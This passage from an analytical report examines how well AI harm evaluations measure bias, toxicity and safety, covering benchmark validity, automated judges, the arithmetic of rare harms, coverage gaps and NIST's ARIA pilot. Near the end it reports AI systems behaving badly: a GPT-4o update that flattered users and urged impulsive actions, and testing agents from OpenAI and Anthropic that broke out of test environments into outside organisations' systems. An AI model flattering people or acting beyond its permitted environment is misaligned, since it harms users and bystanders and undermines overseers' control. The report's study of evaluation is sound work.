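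### How a test drifts away from its subject

Researchers have examined tests for bias more closely than most other tests, with discouraging results. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks for stereotyping: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. Each consists of pairs of contrasting sentences, and the evaluator combines a system's behaviour on the pairs into a score. Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they measured.

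"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a benchmark item that paired "Norwegian" with "salmon". A model that associates Norwegians with salmon harms nobody, but the benchmark counted the association in the same score as hostile stereotypes. A harmless model can therefore look prejudiced, and a developer can improve a model's score by removing associations that never hurt anyone.

Wallach and colleagues attribute some of the problems with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs to the lack of a clear definition of "stereotype". The designers described stereotypes only in general terms and relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is and could reasonably disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as one.

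Winogender and WinoBias had the narrower purpose of testing coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The engineer phoned the nurse because she was late," a program that has learned stereotypes about jobs will tend to link "she" to the nurse, and a test built from many such sentences can reveal this pattern. Evaluators later ran these benchmarks on general-purpose language models and called the result "bias". OpenAI drew on them when it examined images from DALL-E 2, and other prominent tests of image generators also count men and women in different occupations.

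So a test of one linguistic habit came to represent a whole category of harm, first in text and then in pictures. The original test was not at fault. The label on the results became broader while the measurement stayed much the same, so a reader who sees a good "bias" score may assume that the evaluation covered religion or disability.

Weidinger and colleagues found another case of a test being reused. The GPT-3 paper used a modified version of a 2019 test for bias in the sentiment of generated text. DeepMind's researchers repeated that analysis for their model Gopher with more prompts, and Google then used the Gopher prompts to study toxicity in several languages for PaLM 2. Reuse saves developers time and can create common standards, but it also carries old assumptions into new settings. For example, developers mostly train hate speech classifiers on conversations between people on social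 media, and hate speech may look different in a conversation with a chatbot.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how common such weaknesses are beyond these examples. Andrew Bean also led the Oxford experiment with medical chatbots. The team began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how its designers scored the answers, and what the designers concluded.

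Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. When comparing results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so in most of the others a reader cannot tell whether a small gap between two models is due to chance.

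Convenience explains some of the weak designs. In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all their questions from readily available material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy because calculators are not allowed. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how well it handles large numbers.

Only 8.1% of the benchmarks in the review concern alignment, the category closest to safety, and the review leaves out tests that companies keep private. Its percentages are approximate because they depend on reviewers' judgments of validity. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

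### Whether tests of the same harm agree

A test may be good even if the article describing it offers no evidence of validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore compared the results that benchmarks produce. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concern safety, and ranked the models on each one. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order. Eight benchmarks gave unusable rankings, because the models' scores were too close together or because of problems with the answer format, which left 48.

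Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly produced similar rankings of models to others of the same type, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations between rankings were often close to zero or negative among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. How biased a model appears therefore depends heavily on which bias benchmark its developer runs.

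One widely used benchmark, BBQ, asks questions about ambiguous social situations. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage does not tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. To find out which failing the benchmark picks up, Desai and colleagues calculated

average correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average correlation with other bias benchmarks,

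ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. The result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so the score behaves more like a test of reasoning. This matters in practice because it is often the only bias result in the announcement of a commercial model. A developer could raise it by making the model better at reasoning, without making the model any less prejudiced.

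The design of a benchmark also strongly affected the results. A model's ranking for gender bias on BBQ predicted its ranking for racial bias on BBQ better than it predicted its ranking for gender bias on a different benchmark.

One encouraging result came from tests of over-refusal, which researchers built to catch models that turn down harmless requests, a fault that refusal tests cannot detect. As intended, models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench was also much more closely related to other over-refusal benchmarks than to any group of capability benchmarks. It probably helped that refusing a request is a fairly concrete behaviour.

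Desai and colleagues caution that the correlations may be weak because safety concepts have several parts that do not move together. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, combines five signs that need not be correlated. The analysis also does not separate out general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, so they are not an artefact of old systems. Whatever the cause of the weak correlations, a single score labelled "bias" or "safety" is poor evidence of a model's bias or safety in the ordinary sense.

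### Automated judges

When a model answers in free-form text, evaluators have to decide whether each answer is harmful, and there may be hundreds of thousands of answers. They increasingly use an automated judge, a model that labels another model's outputs. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

The usual argument for using an LLM as a judge is that its labels correlate with human ones. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) consider this argument too weak because it assumes that the human labels are valid. But research on human evaluation of generated text has found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions over twenty years.

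Later studies using the SummEval benchmark changed how fluency was defined or scored. The original researchers gave people a definition of fluency and asked them to rate summaries from 1 to 5, comparing several at once. One team that used a model as the judge wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech. A third gave no definition. Each judge's scores may correlate somewhat with the human ratings, but it is hard to know what the two sets of scores have in common.

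Chehbouni and colleagues review research showing that agreement between judges and people varies greatly by task. Agreement can also look better than it is when the human labellers are themselves unsure. Judges often score by their own version of a criterion instead of following the instructions, and they mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge of harm that made the same errors might label a rude answer as dangerous, or miss a dangerous answer because it is polite.

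Desai and colleagues provide newer evidence that automated judging affects results. They tested what best predicted whether two benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension or refusal would rank models alike. Scoring by an automated judge was a strong predictor (a coefficient of 0.526), while measuring the same concept did not help (−0.058). When they distinguished three formats, separating multiple-choice questions from free answers scored by exact match, the concept did matter (0.138), but the format still mattered more (0.275). Part of the judging effect may come from the long answers that need a judge. However, free answers scored by exact match did not differ as clearly from multiple-choice questions, so free-form answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

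Automated judges can still be useful. To select articles, Bean and colleagues used a screening model, which is a simple kind of automated judge. On 50 articles that people had also labelled, it achieved an F1 score of 84%, which combines the share of its selections that were relevant with the share of relevant articles that it selected. People then read every article it had passed. This approach is reasonable when much of the material is relevant and missing a few articles does no harm. But serious harms in ordinary use are rare, and missing one may matter a great deal.

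### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a system gives a million answers and 0.1% of them are harmful. Suppose also that the judge is good, with a sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) of 90% and a specificity (the share of harmless answers it doesn't flag) of 99%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
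| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 1.09% of the answers, nearly eleven times the true rate of harm. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged answers, or about 8%, are harmful. The rest are false alarms, because almost all the answers are harmless and even a 1% error rate on them produces many mistakes.

Simple agreement does not reveal the problem. This judge labels 98.99% of the answers correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The judge's errors also make it hard to compare systems. If a developer halved the rate of harm, the share of flagged answers would fall only from 1.09% to 1.04%. The same judge would look excellent on answers from red teaming if 10% of them were harmful, because about 91% of its flags would then be correct.

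An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let π be the true rate of harm, p the share of answers flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from harmful answers that the judge catches and harmless ones that it mislabels:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With the figures above, π = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%. The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

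In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly, and small mistakes about them have large effects. If the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.5% when it is really 99%, the corrected rate is 0.66%, more than six times too high. If the evaluator believes it is 98.5%, the corrected rate is negative. Checking the judge against human labels on 1,000 harmless answers would leave a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points on the specificity, and so about 0.7 points on the rate of harm, which is only 0.1%. To reduce the margin on the rate of harm to 0.05 points, people would have to label about 190,000 harmless answers. If their labels were accurate, they could reach the same precision without a judge by labelling about 15,000 answers chosen at random.

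The judge's error rates may also change between settings. A judge tested on the blatant failures that red teams collect may miss more of the subtle harm in ordinary conversations. The evaluator also estimates these error rates from human labels, so the formula can at best recover the rate of harm that the human labellers would have reported, including any mistakes they share.

A cheaper approach is to have people check a sample of the answers that the judge flags. In the example, a random 1,000 flagged answers would contain about 83 harmful ones, which puts the rate of detected harm at 0.09%, give or take 0.02 percentage points. This check misses any harmful answers that the judge passed. About 1 in 10,000 passed answers is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain none nine times out of ten. Human checks can therefore establish a lower bound on the rate of harm, but a safety claim needs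 evidence for an upper bound.

### Good enough for a limited claim

Social harms may still be measurable despite these problems, since a measure does not have to be perfect. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues write that there is no definitive answer to how much is enough. They want stronger evidence when more is at stake, and they want evaluators to publish their definition, method and checks. On this view, an imperfect measure can support a claim if the claim is narrow and the imperfections are known and small enough.

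Suppose a news service publishes AI-written reports after an editor has corrected them. It wants to claim that fewer than 1% of its English reports contain a factual error, as judged by two trained checkers with access to the sources. The checkers read 3,000 reports chosen at random and find errors in 12, or 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 0.7%. The service then plants known errors in other reports and finds that the checkers miss one in five. Correcting for missed errors raises the top of the interval to about 0.9% (0.7% divided by 0.8). The measurement still supports the claim because the 1% limit leaves enough margin for the errors the checkers miss.

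This claim concerns errors that trained people can recognise. It leaves open whether readers believed those errors or were harmed by them, so it does not require a valid measure of misinformation. The same 3,000 readings would be far from enough to support a claim that the service's reports "do not misinform the public".

A second measure can strengthen such a claim if it does not share the faults of the first. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that agreement would not show that the scores are valid. Desai and colleagues' findings suggest that two benchmarks with automated judges could also agree because they share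 a fault. The news service would learn more by comparing its checkers' results with the complaints it receives from people named in its reports.

The second premise therefore holds for harms that evaluators can break down into things people can recognise and check, as long as evaluators claim little beyond what they checked. For broad labels such as "bias" or "misinformation", the evidence so far is against the premise. Wallach and colleagues warn that a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another, so even a good measure has to be validated again in each new setting. If the news service started to publish in Welsh, it would have to find out how many errors its Welsh-speaking checkers miss.

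## What comprehensive coverage would require

Starting a Welsh edition would be a small step for the news service, but its evaluators would have new errors, new readers and new checkers to study. The third premise is that evaluators can close gaps of this kind. How hard that is depends on what "comprehensive" means, and people use the word for at least three different standards:

- every harm on an agreed list has a test;
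- evaluators have tested every relevant use and every relevant group of users;
- evaluators also find the harms that nobody thought to list.

A bank could meet the first standard for its customer chatbot by running one test for each listed harm, such as leaks of private data. It would fail the second standard if it tested only in English and one in three customers wrote in Spanish. It would fail the third standard if the chatbot persuaded indebted customers to borrow more and nobody had anticipated that harm.

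### The counts from 2023

For a list of harms, Weidinger and colleagues merged several earlier ones. The result has 21 entries in six areas.

| Area | Listed harms |
|---|---|
| Representation and toxicity | Unfair portrayal of groups; worse performance for some groups; toxic content |
| Misinformation | False beliefs; loss of trust in public information; false content in shared sources such as Wikipedia |
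| Information and safety | Violations of privacy; spread of dangerous information |
| Malicious use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats |
| Human autonomy and integrity | Use of a person's likeness without consent; manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation of people's work or data |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Unequal access to benefits; environmental damage; inequality and insecure work; damage to creative industries; exploitative labour in building the system |

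They then gathered every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. An evaluation qualified if someone had published results from using it on a generative AI system and it either had a set of inputs and a metric or applied a method such as red teaming. They sorted the evaluations by area of harm, kind of output and layer.

According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, 9.1% at the human interaction layer and 5.3% at the systemic impact layer. Three quarters dealt with text. Four evaluations dealt with audio and none with video, although systems could already generate convincing speech and music.

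Even where there were many tests, they were narrow. Of the 83 evaluations of representation harms, 60 covered only text, and 17% measured the association between gender and occupation. Several tests of "discriminatory bias" covered only skin colour or binary gender. Nobody had published a test of whether speech generators produce worse speech in some dialects, even though researchers had documented that speech recognition performs worse on some dialects.

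Rauh and colleagues then searched more systematically. They combed academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the documentation of major models for work from January 2018 to 15 December 2023, and invited other researchers to submit evaluations. They found more than 200 evaluations, with much the same gaps as in the first survey. Again, four covered audio and none covered video, and 23% of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured gender and occupation. The first survey was therefore not narrow only because it relied on a circle of colleagues. The second search covered only publications in English, and neither survey could count tests that companies keep private.

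If anything, these counts overstate the field's coverage. Rauh and colleagues did not check the quality of the evaluations they listed, and many bias tests have serious validity problems, so even ten tests of one harm may cover it badly. An empty category is easier to interpret because it means evaluators have no ready-made tool for studying that harm.

Transcription and captioning, which both papers suggest as a remedy, are quick but lose information. A transcript leaves out sarcasm, and it will look harmless if the problem is that the system imitated a real person's voice. Captioning programs also make mistakes. Rauh and colleagues mention one that tended to label people on motorcycles as men, which would distort any count of men and women in the pictures. Some harms arise only from the combination of words and picture. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a photograph of a skunk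 and abusive under a photograph of a group of people, so testing the words and the picture separately would find nothing wrong.

### What developers and outsiders report

The DeepMind counts are three years old and record which tests existed, not which ones anyone ran on a given model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined what developers and outside evaluators report about particular models. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them written entirely by third parties.

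Each source received a score from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on each of seven subjects. It received 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if readers could understand how the evaluator got the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

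Some of that difference comes from how the team chose its sources. It included release reports whether or not they covered the subjects in question, but found outside studies by searching for those subjects. The trend within the release reports avoids this problem. The table gives yearly averages of the quarterly scores that Reuel and colleagues published, weighted by the number of models.

| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | 2025, to September (47) |
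|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representation | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Labour in data work and content moderation | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

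Every subject except privacy received less detail in 2025 than in 2022, and detail on environmental costs fell the most. The figures for 2022 rest on few models, and the mix of developers changed over the period. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025, when the 11 new models averaged 1.09 for bias.

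Interviews with ten representatives of developers suggest why. One said that developers often run evaluations only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies preferred to report nothing. Developers used to publish environmental figures, so this gap comes from unwillingness to report. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and labour conditions more to a lack of reliable methods.

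Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a model for bias once they have access to it, but they cannot find out from its answers how much energy its training used or what the people who labelled its data earned. Even developers may lack this information. One interviewee complained that some computing providers will not reveal the postcode of a data centre, which a developer needs to work out the environmental impact of the electricity.

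The scores measure how much a source discloses, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society after deployment, so their results cannot be used to update the 85.6% figure. They also did not include the cooperative tests that bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run on dangerous capabilities like biological weapons, so a developer that moved its effort from bias to biosecurity would appear to be doing less.

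Some gaps have narrowed since 2023. Outside evaluators now publish many detailed studies of bias, harmful content and unequal performance, mostly for well-known American and Chinese models, and they have tests for over-refusal. The Oxford experiment with medical chatbots and the laboratory trial of biological assistance both involved human participants, which was rare in 2023. But this work mainly concerns text, and each study or test covers a small part of what evaluators would have to examine.

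### A million combinations

The first standard of coverage, a test for every listed harm, is within reach. There are 21 harms, four kinds of output (text, images, audio and video) and three layers, so a full set needs

21 × 4 × 3 = 252

tests. That is a large programme of research, but many groups could share the work, and a test can serve for more than one model.

Covering uses and users is another matter. Suppose that a system has 20 main uses, that people write to it in 20 languages, and that evaluators want to compare 10 groups of users. Each test then has 20 × 20 × 10 = 4,000 settings, and the total is

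252 × 4,000 = 1,008,000.

The three added figures are invented but modest. Khlaaf lists 17 broad areas of application, from law to conservation, and 19 protected characteristics, most of which divide into several groups.

Many of the million combinations are empty or redundant. For example, the energy used in training does not vary with a user's religion, and a result in Spanish may be a fair guide to the result in Portuguese. But even if evaluators could safely drop 99% of the combinations, about 10,000 would remain. The count also leaves out mixed outputs, such as a picture with a caption. Four kinds of output can occur alone or together in 15 ways, which raises the number of tests from 252 to 945 before accounting for different uses and users.

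Evaluators could test a random sample of combinations instead of all of them. This gives a good estimate of a system's average performance but often misses isolated failures. If a system failed in 1,000 of a million combinations, a random sample of 500 would miss every failure about six times in ten.

The usual proposal, a sensible one when time is limited, is to evaluate the greatest risks first. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose systems list hypothetical uses, trace the steps a user would take in each one, and start with the most dangerous. But ranking risks requires estimating how likely each one is, and the evaluations that would provide those estimates often haven't been done. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood for AI systems as an open problem.

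The ranking also depends on whose losses count. A developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies concentrate on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. A company that tests the ten risks it ranks as most serious may therefore have tested those most harmful to itself. Outsiders can check this only if the company publishes the ranking and its reasons.

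### Restricting the claim to a stated use

Evaluators can also reduce the space they must cover by making narrower claims. Khlaaf compares the problem to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. For AI systems, she recommends an operational design domain that describes the application, the people who use the system or appear in its data, the points at which others can interact with it, the protected characteristics of those it may affect, and the assets at stake. Each intended use then needs its own risk assessment.

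Take an invented pharmacy chain whose assistant answers written questions about over-the-counter medicines in English and Polish. It has one kind of output, one use and two languages. With all 21 harms, three layers and 10 groups of customers, the number of combinations is

21 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 10 = 1,260.

If a documented risk assessment found that only eight of the harms could plausibly arise, 480 would remain. Some of these would share a test, so a determined company could cover them.

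A narrow domain reduces the testing required only while the assistant stays within it. Customers will ask about prescription drugs, or describe a child's symptoms and ask what is wrong. A car built for motorways in clear weather can use maps and sensors to detect that it has left the motorway, but a chatbot can rely only on the customer's words. The evaluators would need to test whether the assistant recognises questions outside its domain and passes them to a pharmacist, because a limit that exists only in the documentation would reduce the testing without making customers safer.

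Whoever draws the boundary may also be tempted to include only what the system does well. Khlaaf's procedure offers some protection because assessors have to consider every category of the domain, including those where they expect no risk. A pharmacy that left pregnant customers out of its tests would at least have to record the omission.

A general-purpose chatbot fits this approach poorly. In 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT "across every culture and context", in the words of OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It would be honest for OpenAI to make separate safety claims for only a few common uses, such as help with programming or school essays, but most uses would then have no safety claim, and users would have little reason to notice where the tested uses ended.

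### Measurements that would do harm

Some combinations should stay empty even if evaluators had the resources to fill them. To find out whether a chatbot gives gay and straight users equally good relationship advice, an evaluator has to know which users are gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a leak of that information could do far more harm than the bias being tested for. Weidinger and colleagues warn that measuring sensitive traits may endanger the communities concerned or conflict with their privacy and dignity.

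Comparing results by ethnicity or gender identity also requires evaluators to assign each person to a category, and publishing the results can make those categories look more fixed than they are. People may also object to being included at all. For example, a speech system that works well on a minority's dialect is more useful to the people who speak it, but it may also make their calls easier to monitor.

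Monitoring real use raises a similar problem on a much larger scale. It is one of the few ways to learn what people do with a system outside a laboratory, but it can mean examining conversations about illness, debt or divorce that people did not expect anyone else to see. Evaluation also takes people's time, and the same small communities may receive repeated requests. People who label harmful outputs have to read or look at them, which is one reason evaluators use automated judges.

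But as Weidinger and colleagues also point out, if an evaluation leaves out a community, nobody assesses the effects on it before release. The people whom measurement would most endanger may also be the most exposed to harm from the system. Evaluators can reduce this conflict by working with volunteers who understand the purpose, letting a community's own organisations hold the data, or relying on interviews rather than records. Where none of this is acceptable, the safety claim should list the group as untested, because missing data is not evidence that the group is safe.

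### A known harm without a test

The third standard, finding harms that nobody has listed, is the hardest to assess in advance. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, shows that a harm can get past a large set of evaluations. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

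Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it at length, tested it for safety, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the staff felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

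OpenAI believes the cause was an interaction between several changes made at once, including the use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Leveson's argument about components also applies to changes within a single model.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, discouraged such behaviour in its published rules for the model, and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Failing to test for a known harm is one of the most basic kinds of failure. OpenAI has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

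More evaluation at the human interaction layer would not have been enough. The user trial belonged to that layer, and its result was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, a measure on which flattering answers score well. Counting layers or tests would have suggested good coverage, although no test measured the harm.

The uses had changed as well. OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A list of uses made in early 2024 might have left it out or ranked it low. Only the staff who talked to the model without a fixed script noticed something wrong before the release. This is good evidence for exploratory testing, and it shows that such testing helps only if a vague doubt can delay a launch. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which described the kinds of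 harm but did not estimate how many people suffered them.

### Harm without a user

In mid-2026 two companies disclosed a kind of harm that the 2023 framework hardly anticipated. Both had been testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay inside closed test environments. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

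Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Two of the three organisations did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic had not noticed either, although the earliest case dated from April. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 98% chance of seeing none of the three incidents.

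These events are hard to place in the three layers. The tests belonged to the capability layer, which examines a model in isolation, and the harm occurred because the isolation failed. Weidinger and colleagues write that evaluation at the human interaction layer always requires human participants, but nobody at the affected organisations was using the models. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, but mainly those that build up as many people adopt a system, and these models were running in tests. The list of harms puts cyberattacks under malicious use, where the system helps a person who intends harm, but no such person was involved. Anthropic also said it had found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. The models did what the evaluation asked, in most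 cases while treating real systems as part of the exercise.

The incidents nevertheless support the idea behind the framework. In a properly sealed environment, the same actions by the same models would have harmed nobody. The danger came from the combination of the model, its tools, network connection and instructions, and its human supervisors. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the test environment also contributed. Leveson's system safety covers all of these factors.

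One repair would be to widen the middle layer from the people who use a system to everyone and everything it can act on. Evaluators would study an agent along with its permissions and surroundings, and check its effects on bystanders as well as whether it completed its task. They would also have to treat the test itself as a possible source of harm, which a framework for judging products before release had little reason to consider. The wider layer would multiply the million combinations, because an agent's surroundings vary at least as much as its users.

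The third premise therefore holds only if "comprehensive" is defined modestly. Evaluators could create a test for every listed harm, but have not yet done so. They could cover the relevant uses and users of a product with a narrow and enforced domain, but not those of a general-purpose chatbot or agent. No list can guarantee that evaluators will find the harms missing from it, so part of the search has to continue after release, and a sound safety argument would have to allow for that.

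## What the evaluations cost and whether cheaper methods work

Looking for harms before and after release takes money, skilled people, access to the system and a lot of time. The fourth premise is that evaluators can do enough of this work before someone has to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system.

Cheap tests tend to be unrealistic. Once a benchmark exists, running a new model through it takes little labour, and other teams can repeat the test exactly. However, the questions stay the same whatever the model answers, and nobody acts on the answers. A study of people using a real product can show what they ask, what they misunderstand and what they do next. But researchers have to recruit and observe those people and interpret their behaviour, and the findings may apply only to that product and those users.

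The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, faced this trade-off when it decided to test AI systems with members of the public. NIST's overview of the programme, *AI Evaluations* (2024), describes tests of the model alone as easier to scale than red teaming or studies of ordinary use, but calls fixed benchmarks "loose proxies" for how people behave. Red teaming reveals faults that a determined person can provoke, but not how often ordinary users run into them. NIST therefore planned to apply all three methods to the same applications.

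### A public pilot with three kinds of test

NIST named the programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2023 DeepMind paper in criticising existing methods for neglecting systemic impacts and how people use AI. The report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes seven applications, all text chatbots, from five organisations.

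ARIA's three levels cover only two of the three layers in the 2023 framework. Model testing belongs to the capability layer and field testing to the human interaction layer. Red teaming falls between them, because NIST had its red teamers rate how much effort an attack took as well as count their successes. No level covers the systemic impact layer, so the pilot can show the cost of evaluating only the other two.

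Each application had to perform one or more of three tasks. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks.

| Scenario | What the application had to do | Risk it stood in for | Scripted prompts in the model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Access to dangerous or private information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit a person's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups | 8 |
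| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Confident false statements | 5 |

Stand-ins spare NIST from handling real personal data or instructions for weapons, and it can reuse them for years. They also weaken external validity. A developer may have put great effort into making a model refuse questions about pathogens and none into making it withhold television spoilers, so the spoiler test could make the model's safeguards look much worse than they are. The test could also make the safeguards look better than they are, since people seeking a weapon will probably try harder to get around them than people seeking spoilers.

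In the model test, a single engineer usually ran the scripted prompts. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the red teamers came from a public competition in September and October 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. Field testers first chatted with an application about anything they liked. They then used it for a task of their own, such as planning a trip they might take, until they felt they had the information they needed. Afterward they filled in a questionnaire, which included a question about how likely they were to cook the suggested meal or take the trip. Their answers measure only intention, since nobody checked what they ate. NIST fairly describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions".

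*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) presents results for three of the applications, one per scenario, using the opinions of 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers. NIST's 2024 overview had suggested that field testing might involve several thousand people, although the plan said that the pilot would be much smaller than the first full evaluation.

### What the pilot found

NIST converted every answer from testers and annotators to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk. It mostly averaged the answers to each question and then averaged across questions, but it used medians for some of the field-testing results. This gave separate scores for the annotators' judgments and the testers' own opinions. In red teaming of the travel application, for example, the annotators' score was 3.52 and the testers' was 2.24, for an average of 2.88. An application's overall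 score is the highest of its scores at the three levels. Greenberg and colleagues call this structure a measurement tree because a reader can trace each score back to the answers behind it.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

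NIST (2025) warns against comparing the columns, since each covers a different application and task. The differences within a column are more informative. The meal planner did badly on the scripted prompts but fairly well with real people. Greenberg and colleagues offer three explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may handle isolated scripted prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals.

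NIST's detailed scores help to separate these explanations, because annotators answered the same five questions about both sets of dialogues. On those questions, the meal planner averaged 6.30 in the scripted test and 2.84 in the field test. Annotators judged both tests, so faults that users overlooked cannot explain the gap. The script is a more likely cause. One of its eight prompts was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Chance may also have contributed, since the samples were small and NIST did not calculate margins of error.

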